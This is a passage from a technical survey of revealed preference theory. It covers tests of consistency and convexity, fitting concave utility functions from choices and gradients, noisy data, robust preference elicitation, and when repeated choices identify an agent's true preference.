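The same reasoning bounds what the agent will buy from a new budget. Suppose it has 10 to spend at prices (1, 2). If it spends everything and buys y units of the second good, it gets 10 − 2y of the first. It would choose y = 5/3 if its utility were U and y = 8/3 if its utility were U′.

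To find every purchase that some fitting function allows, the observer adds each possible purchase to the record and tests GARP. The bundle (6, 1.5) costs only 9 at the new prices, so whatever the agent buys will be strictly revealed preferred to it. GARP therefore requires that the agent couldn't have afforded the new bundle when it bought (6, 1.5). At prices (1, 4) the new bundle costs 10 + 2y, which is more than 12 only if y is greater than 1. The bundle (4, 4) adds no restriction, because the agent can't afford its cost of 12 at the new prices. The two recorded purchases therefore allow any y above 1 and up to 5.

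With all four purchases, y must be at least 2. The bundle (6, 2) costs exactly 10 at the new prices, so the new purchase will be revealed preferred to it. At the prices when the agent bought (6, 2), the new bundle would have cost 10 + y. If y were below 2, that would be less than the 12 the agent spent, which would complete a forbidden cycle. The upper limit is still 5. The four purchases rule out two fifths of the budget line, compared with one fifth for two purchases.

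### Goods the observer doesn't see

These bounds assume the observer sees everything the agent buys. If the observer misses some purchases, many more utility functions fit, and some can fit choices that looked inconsistent.

The agent that bought (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 2) at prices (2, 1) violates GARP if these were the only goods. Suppose it also bought a third good, 1 unit the first time and 3 units the second, and the observer knows these quantities but not the prices. If the third good's price was q on the first occasion, the agent spent 12 + q, and the other bundle would have cost 9 + 3q. If q was above 1.5, the agent couldn't have afforded the other bundle, and its choices satisfy GARP. The observer can therefore conclude that the agent violated GARP only if there is some reason to think that q was at most 1.5.

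An observer who knows nothing about the missing goods can instead assume that the agent weighs the utility of the observed goods against the money it spends on them. The survey by Dziewulski and colleagues includes a model in which expenditure enters the utility function. This assumption can fail too. Each of the two bundles cost 12 when the agent bought it and would have cost 9 on the other occasion. Under this assumption, the agent must have been better off on the first occasion than on the second, because it could have bought the second bundle for less on the first occasion. By the same argument, it must have been better off on the second than on the first, which is a contradiction.

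### Why curved budgets can test convexity

The previous section showed that purchases at fixed prices never contradict concavity. To see whether choices from other budgets can, it is easier to work with convex preferences, under which a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Any concave utility function gives convex preferences, and preferences stay convex when the utility values are relabelled in the same order, although the function may no longer be concave.

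An agent might contradict convexity by buying bundle a on one occasion and bundle b on another, each time when some mixture of the two was strictly cheaper than the bundle it bought. With fixed prices, the cost of a mixture is an average of the costs of a and b, so if the mixture was cheaper than a, b was too. This means a is strictly revealed preferred to b. By the same argument, b is strictly revealed preferred to a. The purchases therefore already violate GARP, and convexity adds nothing to the test.

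This argument fails under rationing. Suppose an agent has 14 to spend on each of two occasions. At prices (1, 2), with a limit of 5 units of the first good, it buys (2, 6). At prices (2, 1), with a limit of 5 units of the second, it buys (6, 2). Neither bundle was available when the agent bought the other, so there is no cycle. But their midpoint, (4, 4), was available both times and cost only 12. The agent therefore strictly prefers both bundles to their midpoint, which is impossible if its preferences are convex.

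An ordinary increasing function can still explain these choices. If the agent can follow only one of two recipes, one using the goods in a ratio of one to three and the other three to one, its utility might be max(min(3x, y), min(x, 3y)). Each purchase then gives it a utility of 6, the most it could get, while (4, 4) gives it 4.

The shape of the budget determines whether convexity is testable. Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli showed in 2009 that a version of GARP is still the exact test for an increasing utility function when prices depend on quantities. Rosa Matzkin showed in 1991 that convexity remains untestable if the bundles outside each budget form a convex set, as happens with bulk discounts. Rations and surcharges for large quantities make budgets bulge outwards, and then convexity can fail even though GARP holds.

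Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, give a practical test for budgets of any shape. It relies on the fact that any finite collection of bundles has a worst member:

1. Start with all the bundles the agent chose, and add every mixture of them. If preferences are convex, all of these are at least as good as the worst bundle in the collection.
2. Add any bundle that is revealed preferred to something already in the set, then add the new mixtures, and keep going until nothing changes.
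3. Look for chosen bundles that could be the worst. Such a bundle can't be strictly revealed preferred to anything in the enlarged set. If there are none, no convex preference fits.
4. Otherwise, remove these candidates from the collection and repeat with the bundles that remain. The choices pass if none remain.

In the rationing example the test fails immediately, because both purchases are strictly revealed preferred to (4, 4). The test takes at most one round per chosen bundle, so 30 bundles need at most 30 rounds, even though they form about a billion possible collections.

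Choices that pass the test can be fitted by an increasing, quasi-concave function, but that function may have to be discontinuous. In one of Quah and Tang's examples, the agent chooses (0, 3) from one budget and (6, 0) from another, and (6, 0) must be better than (0, 3). If utility were continuous, bundles slightly worse than (6, 0) would also be better than (0, 3), and by quasi-concavity, mixtures of those bundles with (0, 3) would be at least as good as (0, 3). But some of those mixtures lie strictly inside the first budget, so they must be worse than (0, 3). The example refutes part of a 2014 theorem by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, which would have guaranteed a continuous function. The discontinuity does little harm to prediction, since the fitted function still has a best option in every closed and bounded budget.

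With fixed prices, the convexity of preferences cannot be tested, even with infinitely many purchases. Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, proves that some quasi-concave utility function fits any purchases that satisfy GARP, but also gives infinite data sets that no concave function fits.

### What stronger assumptions buy

An assumption that the data can't test may still narrow the set of fitting functions. In the two-purchase example, (5, 2.75) is halfway between (4, 4) and (6, 1.5). Every concave fitting function ranks it above (6, 1.5), since it is an average of that bundle and a better one. An observer who doesn't assume convexity can't infer this ranking, because the agent couldn't have afforded (5, 2.75) when it bought (6, 1.5), and (5, 2.75) doesn't contain more of both goods, so an increasing fitting function that isn't concave can rank it lower.

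Without assuming convexity, *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2016) identifies the rankings shared by all continuous, strictly increasing utility functions that fit the choices. Quah and Tang do the same for convex preferences. To check whether x must be at least as good as y, the observer assumes that y is strictly better than x and reruns the convexity test with this added assumption. If the test fails, every convex preference that fits the choices ranks x at least as high as y.

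Nishimura and colleagues also let the observer replace "more is better" with any ranking the agent is sure to respect. Suppose the two goods are payouts from a fair coin flip, x for heads and y for tails. An agent that cares only about the odds of each payout is indifferent between (x, y) and (y, x). Dziewulski and colleagues show that a single purchase can then be inconsistent. For example, an agent that buys (1, 0) at prices (2, 1) could have bought (0, 2), which offers twice the payout at the same odds.

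Assuming more about the form of the utility function also narrows the predictions. The table shows how much of the second good the agent might buy at prices (1, 2) with a budget of 10, given only the original two purchases.

| Assumption | Possible amounts of the second good |
|---|---|
| More is better | above 1, up to 5 |
| Payouts on a fair coin, and only the odds matter | above 1, up to 3.33 |
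| Additive separability, with diminishing returns | 1.5 to 4 |
| Expected utility on a fair coin, with diminishing returns | 1.5 to 3.33 |
| Homothetic preferences | 1.67 to 3.33 |

With a fair coin, the agent never buys more of the second payout than of the first, because it could swap the two amounts and save money.

Additive separability means that utility is a sum, v(x) + w(y), so the marginal utility of each good depends only on the amount of that good. When the agent bought (6, 1.5) at prices (1, 4), the marginal utility of the second good was four times that of the first. If the agent bought less than 1.5 of the second good at the new prices (1, 2), it would have more than 7 of the first, and the ratio of marginal utilities would be at least four. The ratio should be two at those prices, so 1.5 is the lower limit. Comparing the new purchase with (4, 4) in the same way gives the upper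 limit of 4. Expected utility on a fair coin is the special case in which v and w are the same function, so both sets of limits apply.

Homothetic preferences don't change when all quantities double, so the ratio in which the agent buys the two goods depends only on prices. The agent bought equal amounts at prices (1, 1) and a quarter as much of the second good as of the first at (1, 4), so at (1, 2) the ratio of the second good to the first must lie between 1/4 and 1.

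Assuming expected utility also determines some rankings that the two purchases alone do not. Let λ be the marginal utility of payout at 6. The purchase of (6, 1.5) implies that marginal utility at 1.5 is 4λ. Moving from (4, 4) to (10, 3.5) raises one payout from 4 to 10, which gains more than 2λ because the first two units are worth at least λ each. It lowers the other payout by half a unit, which loses at most 2λ because a unit in that range is worth at most 4λ. The agent must therefore prefer (10, 3.5).

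If the agent maximises utility minus expenditure, utility is measured in money, and we can also infer from choices how much better one bundle is than another. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) derives bounds on such differences. These bounds would be meaningless in Varian's setting, where utility has no units. Suppose an agent buys 1 unit of a good one day and 3 units the next, both times at a price of 1. Since it could have bought either amount each time, the two extra units must be worth exactly 2 to it. If its utility function is concave, each extra unit is worth exactly 1. Without concavity, the first might be worth almost nothing and the second almost 2.

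Assumptions like these can be false. Quah and Tang test some of them on data from an experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in which 103 subjects each faced 37 pairs of lotteries and chose one of five mixtures of each pair. If subjects only have to prefer better odds of higher payouts, the choices of 100 of them fit some preference, and the same 100 fit a convex one. If they must also be risk-averse, meaning they dislike any spread in payouts that leaves the average unchanged, only 20 fit some preference, and 19 fit one that is also convex. Some of the failures may be slips, but even when Quah and Tang drop whichever single choice helps each subject most, only 46 subjects fit a risk-averse preference, and 34 fit one that is also convex. For most of these subjects, assuming risk aversion to narrow the set of utility functions would have left none that fit.

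## Fitting a concave function to points and gradients

A purchase gives the direction of the utility gradient λp at one bundle, but not its length, because λ is unknown. In the equivalent geometric description in *Some new approximation results for utilities in revealed preference theory* (Eberhard, Schreider and colleagues, 2009), each purchase gives the orientation of the indifference curve through one bundle, and the observer has to reconstruct whole curves from these orientations.

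An observer who also knew the lengths of the gradients could learn much more. In the running example, the agent buys (4, 4) at prices (1, 1) and (6, 1.5) at prices (1, 4). Both purchases are optimal for the utility function ln x + ln y, with λ₁ = 1/4 and λ₂ = 1/6. Given λ₁ and λ₂, the Afriat inequalities limit the difference in utility between the bundles to the range from 0.125 to 1.33, and the actual difference is 0.575. Without λ₁ and λ₂, the difference could be any positive number.

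Purchases don't supply this information, but choices among lotteries give utility levels, and an agent that is still learning what to do may reveal its gradients.

### Bounds from above and below

Suppose the observer knows the level uᵢ and the gradient gᵢ of a concave function U at several bundles xᵢ. Since U never rises above its tangent planes, U(z) ≤ uᵢ + gᵢ·(z − xᵢ) for every i. The lower envelope of the tangent planes is therefore an upper bound on U.

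If z is a weighted average of observed bundles, concavity implies that U(z) is at least the same weighted average of their utilities, which gives a lower bound. When several weighted averages produce z, the one with the highest average utility gives the tightest bound, and a linear program can find it. The resulting lower bound is the concave hull of the points, the lowest concave function that passes through or above all of them.

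The square root function has levels 1 and 2 and slopes 1/2 and 1/4 at the observed points 1 and 4. At 2.25, the two tangent lines have heights 1.625 and 1.5625, so the upper bound is 1.5625. The straight line between the two points has height 1 + 1.25/3, or about 1.417, which is the lower bound. The true value is 1.5.

These are the tightest bounds that hold for every concave function with the given levels and slopes. The upper bound, the minimum of the two tangents, is one such function. The lower bound, the straight line between the two points, has the wrong slope at both ends, but smooth concave functions with the right levels and slopes can come as close to it as we like.

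The slopes matter mainly for the upper bound. An observer who knew only the two levels would still have the lower bound of 1.417, but would need to assume that more is better to get any upper bound on U(2.25), and that bound would be 2.

These bounds let the observer predict some choices. An even chance of 1 or 4 has an expected utility of 1.5. The upper bound on utility reaches 1.5 at 2, and the lower bound reaches it at 2.5. If the agent maximises expected utility, it therefore prefers the lottery to any sure amount below 2, and prefers any sure amount above 2.5 to the lottery. For amounts in between, the observer can't tell which the agent prefers.

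Levels uᵢ and gradients gᵢ at bundles xᵢ can come from a concave function exactly when uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + gᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) for every pair of bundles. The Afriat inequalities are this condition with gᵢ = λᵢpᵢ, except that the observer can choose the uᵢ and λᵢ. Eberhard and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring every λᵢ to be at least 1 and minimizing their sum. They use this rule to fit Afriat's function to samples of 40 and 60 purchases by an agent with a Cobb–Douglas utility function, a product of powers of the quantities.

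The rule does not always select a single function. In the two-purchase example, it sets both λs to 1 but lets u₁ − u₂ take any value from 0.5 to 8. The functions U and U′ from the previous section both satisfy the rule, although they rank (10, 1) and (4, 4) differently.

### Functions without sharp bends

The slope of the envelope of the two tangents drops abruptly from 1/2 to 1/4 at 2. The observer may think it more plausible that the agent's marginal utility changes gradually, and can express this by assuming that the gradient is L-Lipschitz, meaning that between any two bundles it changes by at most L times the distance between them.

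Mathematicians usually state the relevant results for convex functions, because they work with minimisation problems. A function U is concave exactly when −U is convex, so the observer can reverse the signs of the levels and gradients, apply the convex result, and reverse the signs in its conclusion. Upper bounds then become lower bounds, and minima become maxima.

Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur (2017) proved the exact condition in *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods*. Levels fᵢ and gradients gᵢ come from some convex function with an L-Lipschitz gradient exactly when, for every pair,

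fⱼ ≥ fᵢ + gᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) + ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²/(2L).

For a concave utility function, the condition becomes

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + gᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) − ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²/(2L).

The new last term reflects the limit on how quickly U can bend. If the gradients at two bundles differ, U must curve away from its tangent plane between them. The bend must be gradual, so it leaves a gap between U and the plane.

For the square root observed at 1 and 4, the condition holds only if L is at least 1/8. Its slope changes at a rate of up to 1/4 on this interval, so the correct assumption is L = 1/4. The table shows what each assumption implies about U(2.25), whose true value is 1.5.

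| Assumption | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Concave | 1.417 | 1.563 |
| Concave, with L = 1/4 | 1.461 | 1.555 |
| Concave, with L = 1/8 | 1.527 | 1.527 |

With L = 1/8, only one function fits between the two points, and it is not the true utility function. The observer could not tell from the data that L is too small, because two points and two slopes rule out a value of L only when it is below 1/8.

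Azagra, Le Gruyer and Mudarra (2018) give an explicit formula for a smooth convex function that fits. The version for a concave utility function goes as follows:

1. At each observed bundle, draw the downward-curving paraboloid uᵢ + gᵢ·(z − xᵢ) − (L/2)‖z − xᵢ‖². It has the right level and gradient at xᵢ and bends away as fast as L allows, so U can't be below it anywhere.
2. At every z, take the height of the highest paraboloid.
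3. Take the lowest concave function that is never below this surface.

In the original, convex version, the paraboloids curve upwards and step 2 takes the lowest one. Step 3 then takes the convex hull, the highest convex function that never exceeds the surface.

For the square root with L = 1/4, the result follows the first parabola from 1 to 1.75, a straight line to 3.75, and then the second parabola. At 2.25 it equals 1.461, the lower bound in the table. It peaks at 5 and then declines, so an observer who believes that more is better has to add that belief as a separate constraint.

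A limit on L rules out little when the data are purchases. Halving every u and λ halves the slack in the Afriat inequalities but quarters the new term, because that term is a squared difference of gradients. So if the Afriat inequalities hold strictly, the observer can satisfy the smooth version for any L by scaling every u and λ down far enough. The limit is informative only when something else fixes the scale of utility.

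### Noisy utility levels

If the observer measures utility levels with error, the measurements may not fit any concave function. Suppose an agent rates 1, 2 and 3 units of a good at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8. Concavity requires the rating for 2 units to be at least 1.4, the average of the other two.

Convex regression, named for the convex version of the problem, finds the concave function closest to the measurements. If yᵢ is the measured level at xᵢ, the observer chooses levels uᵢ and gradients gᵢ to minimise the sum of (yᵢ − uᵢ)², subject to uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + gᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) for every pair i, j. For the three ratings, the best levels are 0.933, 1.333 and 1.733. They lie on a straight line because the method changes the ratings only enough to remove the dip, and a straight line is already concave.

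The solution consists of finitely many levels and gradients. The observer usually turns it into a function by taking the lower envelope of the corresponding planes, which makes the fit piecewise linear. The sum of squares depends only on the fitted levels at the observed bundles, so any other concave function through those levels fits the measurements equally well.

The method needs no formula for U, but it needs a lot of data when there are many goods. For bounded concave functions of d variables with bounded slopes, the mean squared error of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)), where n is the number of measurements. Halving the typical error takes about 6 times as many measurements with one good, 8 times as many with two and 128 times as many with ten. Kur, Gao, Guntuboyina and Sen proved in 2020 that the mean squared error of least squares shrinks more slowly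 when d is 5 or more, in proportion to about n^(−2/d). With ten goods, least squares therefore needs about 1,000 times as many measurements to halve the typical error.

### Noisy choices

An observer who sees only purchases has no utility levels to regress on, and so needs another measure of how badly a utility function fits. Inverse optimisation starts from the conditions that an optimal choice must satisfy. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011), in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, look for the function that violates these conditions least. For an agent that buys some of every good, the condition is ∇U(xₜ) = λₜpₜ. The observer chooses the parameters of U and the λs together to minimise the differences between the two sides. If U is a weighted sum of known functions, its gradient is linear in the weights, and a standard solver can find the best weights.

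Suppose the observer assumes U = a ln x + (1 − a) ln y. An agent with this utility spends a share a of its budget on the first good. Our agent spends exactly half each time, so a = 0.5 fits with no violation. Now suppose the second purchase had been (7, 1.25), which also costs 12. The first purchase still implies a = 0.5, but the second implies a = 0.583. Minimising the sum of squared violations gives a compromise of about 0.539.

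The weights on the two logarithms must add up to 1 to rule out the constant function, which would again fit any purchases.

The size of a violation also depends on how the observer writes the utility function. The functions xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ and a ln x + (1 − a) ln y rank all bundles in the same order, but their gradients differ in length, so switching from one to the other changes the weights the method gives the two purchases and slightly changes its estimate of a. Errors in the choices also needn't average out. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq showed in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2018) that this kind of estimate can converge to the wrong parameters however much data the observer collects.

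Grześkiewicz (2025), in *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes*, measures the misfit in money. The algorithm, PEARL (short for Preference Extraction and Reward Learning), starts with a guess at U and repeats two steps:

1. For each purchase, it finds the cheapest bundle that is at least as good, according to the current U, as the one the agent bought. It does this numerically, by alternating between small changes in the bundle's cost and corrections that return it to the right level of utility.
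2. It adds up the differences between what the agent spent and what these bundles would have cost, then adjusts the parameters of U to reduce the total.

For example, if a were 0.8, the bundle (5.28, 1.32) would give the same utility as (4, 4). It costs 6.60 at prices (1, 1), so an agent with this utility would have wasted 1.40 by buying (4, 4) for 8. PEARL reduces the waste by lowering the utility of (5.28, 1.32) relative to that of (4, 4). Grześkiewicz's printed formula for this adjustment has the wrong sign. At a = 0.5, the cheapest equally good bundle is (4, 4) itself, so the waste is zero.

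This approach avoids two of the problems with measuring violations of the optimality conditions. Relabelling the utility levels doesn't affect it, because the cheapest equally good bundle depends only on how the function ranks bundles. It also heavily penalises a constant function, because such a function makes an empty basket as good as anything the agent bought.

PEARL can fit any concave, increasing formula, but Grześkiewicz also proposes a neural network for observers who don't want to choose one. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed curve. If the weights are never negative and the curves are increasing and concave, the whole network is an increasing and concave function of the quantities. This works because adding concave functions together, or applying an increasing concave function to one, gives another concave function. Grześkiewicz builds the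 curves from the hyperbolic tangent, the sigmoid and the logarithm. Unlike Afriat's function, the network can be smooth and strictly concave, so it can predict a single purchase from each budget.

In simulations without noise, PEARL recovered the true parameters when Grześkiewicz gave it the right formula, and the network predicted purchases and their response to prices with almost no error. With noisy purchases, PEARL predicted better than the machine learning methods that Grześkiewicz used as a benchmark. However, the simulated agents were utility maximisers, which favours a method that assumes utility maximisation. Smooth predictions are also not necessarily more accurate. Our agent's two purchases still allow a wide range of choices from a new budget, and which of these a network with zero waste predicts depends on its design and starting point.

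Two of the paper's other claims are weaker. PEARL first tests the purchases for GARP and, if they fail, multiplies every bundle by the same number below 1 to correct them. As described, this can't remove a violation, because it doesn't change which of two bundles costs more. Grześkiewicz also argues that PEARL separates the effect of prices from that of changing tastes, because it holds the utility function fixed and treats departures from it as shocks. But PEARL estimates that function from the same purchases, so if the agent tended to want a good more when it was expensive, the fitted function would partly reflect that pattern.

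### Watching an agent learn

An agent that has found its best option without a budget constraint reveals only that the gradient there is zero, but one that is still searching can reveal much more. Krishnamurthy studies a radar that improves a setting θ by stochastic gradient steps. At each step, the radar uses noisy data to estimate which direction would raise its expected reward R(θ), then moves slightly in that direction. The observer sees the series of settings and the noisy gradient at each one.

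An observer who saw only the radar's settings could compute each gradient by dividing the change between successive settings by the step size. If the step size were unknown but constant, all the gradients would share one unknown factor, whereas each purchase has its own unknown λ. The observer could therefore compare the lengths of gradients at different settings and recover differences in reward, up to a common scale.

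The observer can't choose where the radar evaluates its gradients. Krishnamurthy's solution, passive Langevin dynamics, gives the observer a moving point of its own. At each step, the point moves in the direction of the radar's latest gradient and also receives a random push. The gradient moves it farther when the radar's setting is closer to the point. With the right balance between the two movements, the time the point spends near each setting becomes proportional to the exponential of R there. If it spends e², or about 7.4, times as long near setting A as near setting B, then R(A) − R(B) = 2.

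This method doesn't assume that R is concave, and it can follow a reward function that changes slowly, but it works only where the radar's settings are scattered widely enough to supply gradients. Krishnamurthy's analysis is also asymptotic, so it gives no bound on the error from a finite record.

### Choosing on behalf of an agent

An observer may have to act before the data identify the agent's utility function. A financial adviser, for example, recommends investments after asking a client a few questions. The traditional approach is to estimate utility at several points and draw one curve through them. Liu, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, follow Armbruster and Delage in considering this risky, since other plausible curves nearby may favour different decisions. Preference robust optimisation keeps the whole set of plausible functions. It scores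 each option by its lowest expected utility across that set, then picks the option with the highest score.

To keep such decisions from being too cautious, the adviser needs to shrink the set with few questions. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) design such questions in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*. They assume that the utility function u is increasing and concave, with a slope of at most L, and set u(0) = 0 for the worst outcome and u(1) = 1 for the best. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, each question offers the agent a choice between a sure outcome r and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The answer shows whether u(r) is at least p or at most p.

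Chen and colleagues set r where the gap between the highest and lowest possible utility is widest, and p halfway between the two. In their example L is 10, so before any questions u(r) lies between r and the smaller of 10r and 1. The gap is widest at r = 0.1, where utility could be anything from 0.1 to 1, so the first question uses p = 0.55. The agent in the example has u(0.1) = 0.61 and takes the sure outcome. That answer raises the lower bound and halves the area between the bounds, from 0.45 to 0.225. An older method picks r at random. In the example it picks 0.7, and the answer reduces the area only to 0.375.

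The lower bound always consists of straight lines joining the lowest possible utilities at the outcomes in the questions, and it is itself one of the plausible functions. The upper bound may not be a plausible function. Suppose the only answer so far shows that u(0.5) is at most 0.6. Then the highest possible value of u(0.25) is 0.4, because if it were higher, a concave function with u(0.5) at most 0.6 couldn't reach u(1) = 1. For a similar reason, the highest possible value of u(0.75) is 0.9. But a function with u(0.25) = 0.4 can't exceed 0.8 at 0.75, so no plausible function reaches both limits. The upper bound has a slope of 0.8 just before 0.5 and 1.2 just after it, so it isn't concave.

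Chen and colleagues therefore define the largest utility function as the plausible one with the greatest area beneath it. They regard the smallest function as a pessimistic choice and the largest as an optimistic one, and recommend the average of the two. The average is always plausible, because a mixture of two concave functions that fit the answers also fits them.

The robust rule is pessimistic in that it assumes low utility, which is different from avoiding risk. The lower bound is a plausible utility function and gives every option its worst case, so the rule maximises expected utility under the lower bound. Before any questions, the lower bound is the straight line u(r) = r, and the rule picks the option with the highest average outcome. It would choose an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, with expected utility 0.5, over a sure 0.45. The agent in the example would strongly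 prefer the sure 0.45, which gives it a utility of 0.99. After the first question, the lower bound at 0.45 rises to 0.725, and the rule picks the sure outcome. Using the average of the smallest and largest functions would have picked it from the start.

Chen and colleagues prove that their method eventually identifies the agent's utility function, but the guaranteed rate is far too slow to be useful. With L = 10, their formula requires about 4,400 questions to ensure an error below 0.1 everywhere. In their numerical tests, the set of possible utility functions shrank much faster than with existing methods. Both the proof and the method assume the agent never makes a mistake, because a single wrong answer can permanently exclude the true function from the set.

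Decisions over several periods raise a further problem, because the agent's preferences may depend on past events. Liu and colleagues give the example that people valued wearing a mask much more in 2020 than in normal times. They let the plausible utility functions in each period depend on those events, and show that the robust rule is then time consistent, meaning the adviser will still want to follow the original plan later.

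This can fail if the same function must apply in every situation. When making the plan, the adviser finds the function that is worst on average across all the situations that might arise. Once one has arisen, only that situation matters, and a different function may be worst. If each situation has its own set of functions, the adviser finds the worst function for each situation separately, and the answer is the same before and after the situation arises.

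## When more choices lead to the true utility function

When an agent maximises a utility function, each new choice the observer collects can only remove functions from the set that fits, but the set may stop shrinking while it still contains wrong functions. For example, x + y fits every purchase by the earlier agent with utility x² + y², however long the observer watches.

### More and more budgets

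Mas-Colell's *On Revealed Preference Analysis* (1978) gave conditions under which an observer can pick any preference that fits the purchases so far, pick again after each new purchase, and have the picks converge to the agent's own preference. Every budget must have exactly one best bundle, which excludes an agent with utility x² + y² because it has two best bundles when prices are equal. The observed budgets must come arbitrarily close to every possible budget. There is also a condition on demand at extreme prices, and an income-Lipschitz condition, which requires that an extra unit of income never change the agent's purchases by more than some fixed amount.

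To see why income matters, let e be the money the agent needs, at given prices, to be as well off as with some reference bundle. If the price of a good rises slightly, e must rise by that increase times the amount of the good the agent buys. Demand therefore gives the slope of e, and the observer can trace out an indifference curve by following this slope from price to price. This works only if the slopes determine a single path. For example, the equation dy/dt = 2√y does not have a unique solution starting from y = 0, because y can stay at 0 or grow as t². Near y = 0, the slope changes infinitely fast with y, which a Lipschitz condition rules out.

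Without such conditions, two different preferences can produce the same purchases from every budget. *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* (Mas-Colell, 1977) gives an example due to Lloyd Shapley. The two preferences' indifference curves have the same slope at every bundle the agent buys, and purchases reveal only those slopes. If an observer could instead offer the agent a choice between just two bundles that the preferences rank differently, the choice would show which preference the agent has.

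### More and more pairs

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) studies an observer who offers an agent one pair of options after another, with the agent picking one from each pair. The options used must eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the observer must eventually offer every pair of them. The agent's preference must also be continuous, since otherwise we could infer nothing from its choices about options near the ones offered.

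These requirements are not enough. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the agent always picks the larger. The utility function x fits these choices, but so does min(x, 1/2), which gives every number above 1/2 the same utility. Either pick is consistent with a tie, so no number of choices can rule out the second function.

Chambers and colleagues exclude such functions by assuming local strictness. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′ arbitrarily close to x and y, respectively, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. The preference represented by min(x, 1/2) violates this condition at 0.6 and 0.8, because both options and all those near them have utility 1/2.

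If two different preferences are both continuous and locally strict, the observer will eventually offer a pair that they rank in opposite order. Suppose A ranks x at least as high as y, while B ranks y strictly higher. By local strictness, A ranks some x′ near x strictly above some y′ near y, and by continuity, B still ranks y′ strictly above x′ if x′ and y′ are close enough to x and y. Also by continuity, both rankings hold for all options sufficiently close to x′ and y′. The observer will eventually offer one option near x′ and one near y′, and the agent's choice will rule out either A or B.

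So at most one locally strict preference can survive all the choices, but the preferences the observer picks to fit them may not approach it. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the agent prefers larger numbers, and the observer never offers 0. After any finite number of choices, every number offered is above 1/k for some large k. Take a function that equals 1 at 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at 1/k, and then rises in a straight line to 1 at 1. It is locally strict and fits every choice so far, yet it ranks 0 equal to the best option. The observer can repeat this mistake forever with larger and larger k.

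An early version of the paper, *Preference Identification* (2017), proves that the outcome can be even worse if continuity is the only restriction. Whatever the agent's preference, the observer can at every stage pick a preference that fits all the choices seen so far and still converge to indifference among all options. This can happen because a fitting utility function can rise and fall arbitrarily fast between the options already offered, so that near any two options there are some pairs ranked in one order and some in the other.

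The remedy is to require a closed class of preferences, in which no sequence can converge to a preference outside the class. The functions above violate this condition because 0 is tied with everything in their limit, so the limit is not locally strict. If the class is closed and its preferences are locally strict, any sequence of fitting preferences has a convergent subsequence whose limit is in the class and fits every choice. Only one preference in the class fits every choice, so the whole sequence converges to it.

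For bundles of goods, both properties follow from the assumption that more is better. The two purchases in the running example don't determine how the agent ranks (4, 4) and (10, 1). Suppose the agent's utility is ln x + ln y, and the observer happens to offer a choice between (3.9, 3.9) and (10.1, 1.1). The agent picks the first. Since (4, 4) is better than (3.9, 3.9), and (10, 1) is worse than (10.1, 1.1), every increasing utility function consistent with this choice ranks (4, 4) above (10, 1).

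Convergence of preferences means that if the agent strictly prefers x to y, then after enough choices every preference that fits those choices ranks x above y, and ranks nearby options the same way. The theorem gives no bound on how many choices are enough. The closer x and y are in utility, the closer an offered pair must be to them before the agent's choice from that pair determines how they are ranked.

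The observer doesn't have to assume that the agent has a continuous preference for which more is better. *Preference Identification* shows that either the choices eventually contradict every such preference, or the set of such preferences that fit the choices shrinks towards a single preference. That limit may be intransitive. In an example that Chambers and colleagues adapt from Birgit Grodal, transitive preferences fit every finite set of choices, but they converge to a preference under which one bundle is tied with many others that are not tied with each other. If the agent has a transitive preference that is continuous and for which more is better, the limit is that preference.

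### From preferences to utilities

Knowing the ranking does not guarantee a sensible estimate of the utilities. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows this for expected utility, where the theory fixes utility except for its zero point and scale.

Take the agent for whom tea has utility 0, coffee 0.4 and cocoa 1. Suppose that after k choices the observer reports the utilities 1 − 1/k, 1 − 0.6/k and 1. For k = 10 these are 0.9, 0.94 and 1, and for k = 1,000 they are 0.999, 0.9994 and 1. Each report is the true function multiplied by 1/k, with 1 − 1/k added, so it predicts every choice among lotteries perfectly. But the reports converge to a function that gives all three drinks a utility of 1, which represents an agent that doesn't care what it drinks. Chambers and colleagues build their sequence in the same way, keeping the vector of utilities at length 1.

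The failure arises because the observer fixed only one feature of the utility scale when two were free. Coffee lies 40% of the way from tea to cocoa in every report, so an observer who looked at that ratio would lose no information. For expected utility over a finite set of prizes, the 2021 paper avoids this failure by making the utilities sum to zero as well as have length 1.

*Recovering Utility* gives a fix that also works for more elaborate models of choice under uncertainty. If the prizes are amounts of money between a and b, and more money is better, then every possible agent ranks a last and b first, so the observer can set u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1 for the agent and every candidate. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the utility of a sure amount x is then the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that pays b with probability p and a otherwise.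 With this scaling, if the estimated preferences converge to the agent's, the estimated utilities do too. Suppose instead that the estimated utilities of x converged to 0.7 when the true value is 0.6. In the limit, the agent would have to be indifferent between x and a 0.7 chance of b, as well as between x and a 0.6 chance, which is impossible because a higher chance of the best prize is strictly better.

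The same method recovers an agent's beliefs. If payments depend on events such as rain, and the agent maximises expected utility using its own probabilities, the estimates of those probabilities converge to the true values, as does the estimate of u. The observer must know in advance which changes the agent would consider improvements. This is possible with money, because agents prefer more of it, but not with places at different schools, because families rank schools differently.

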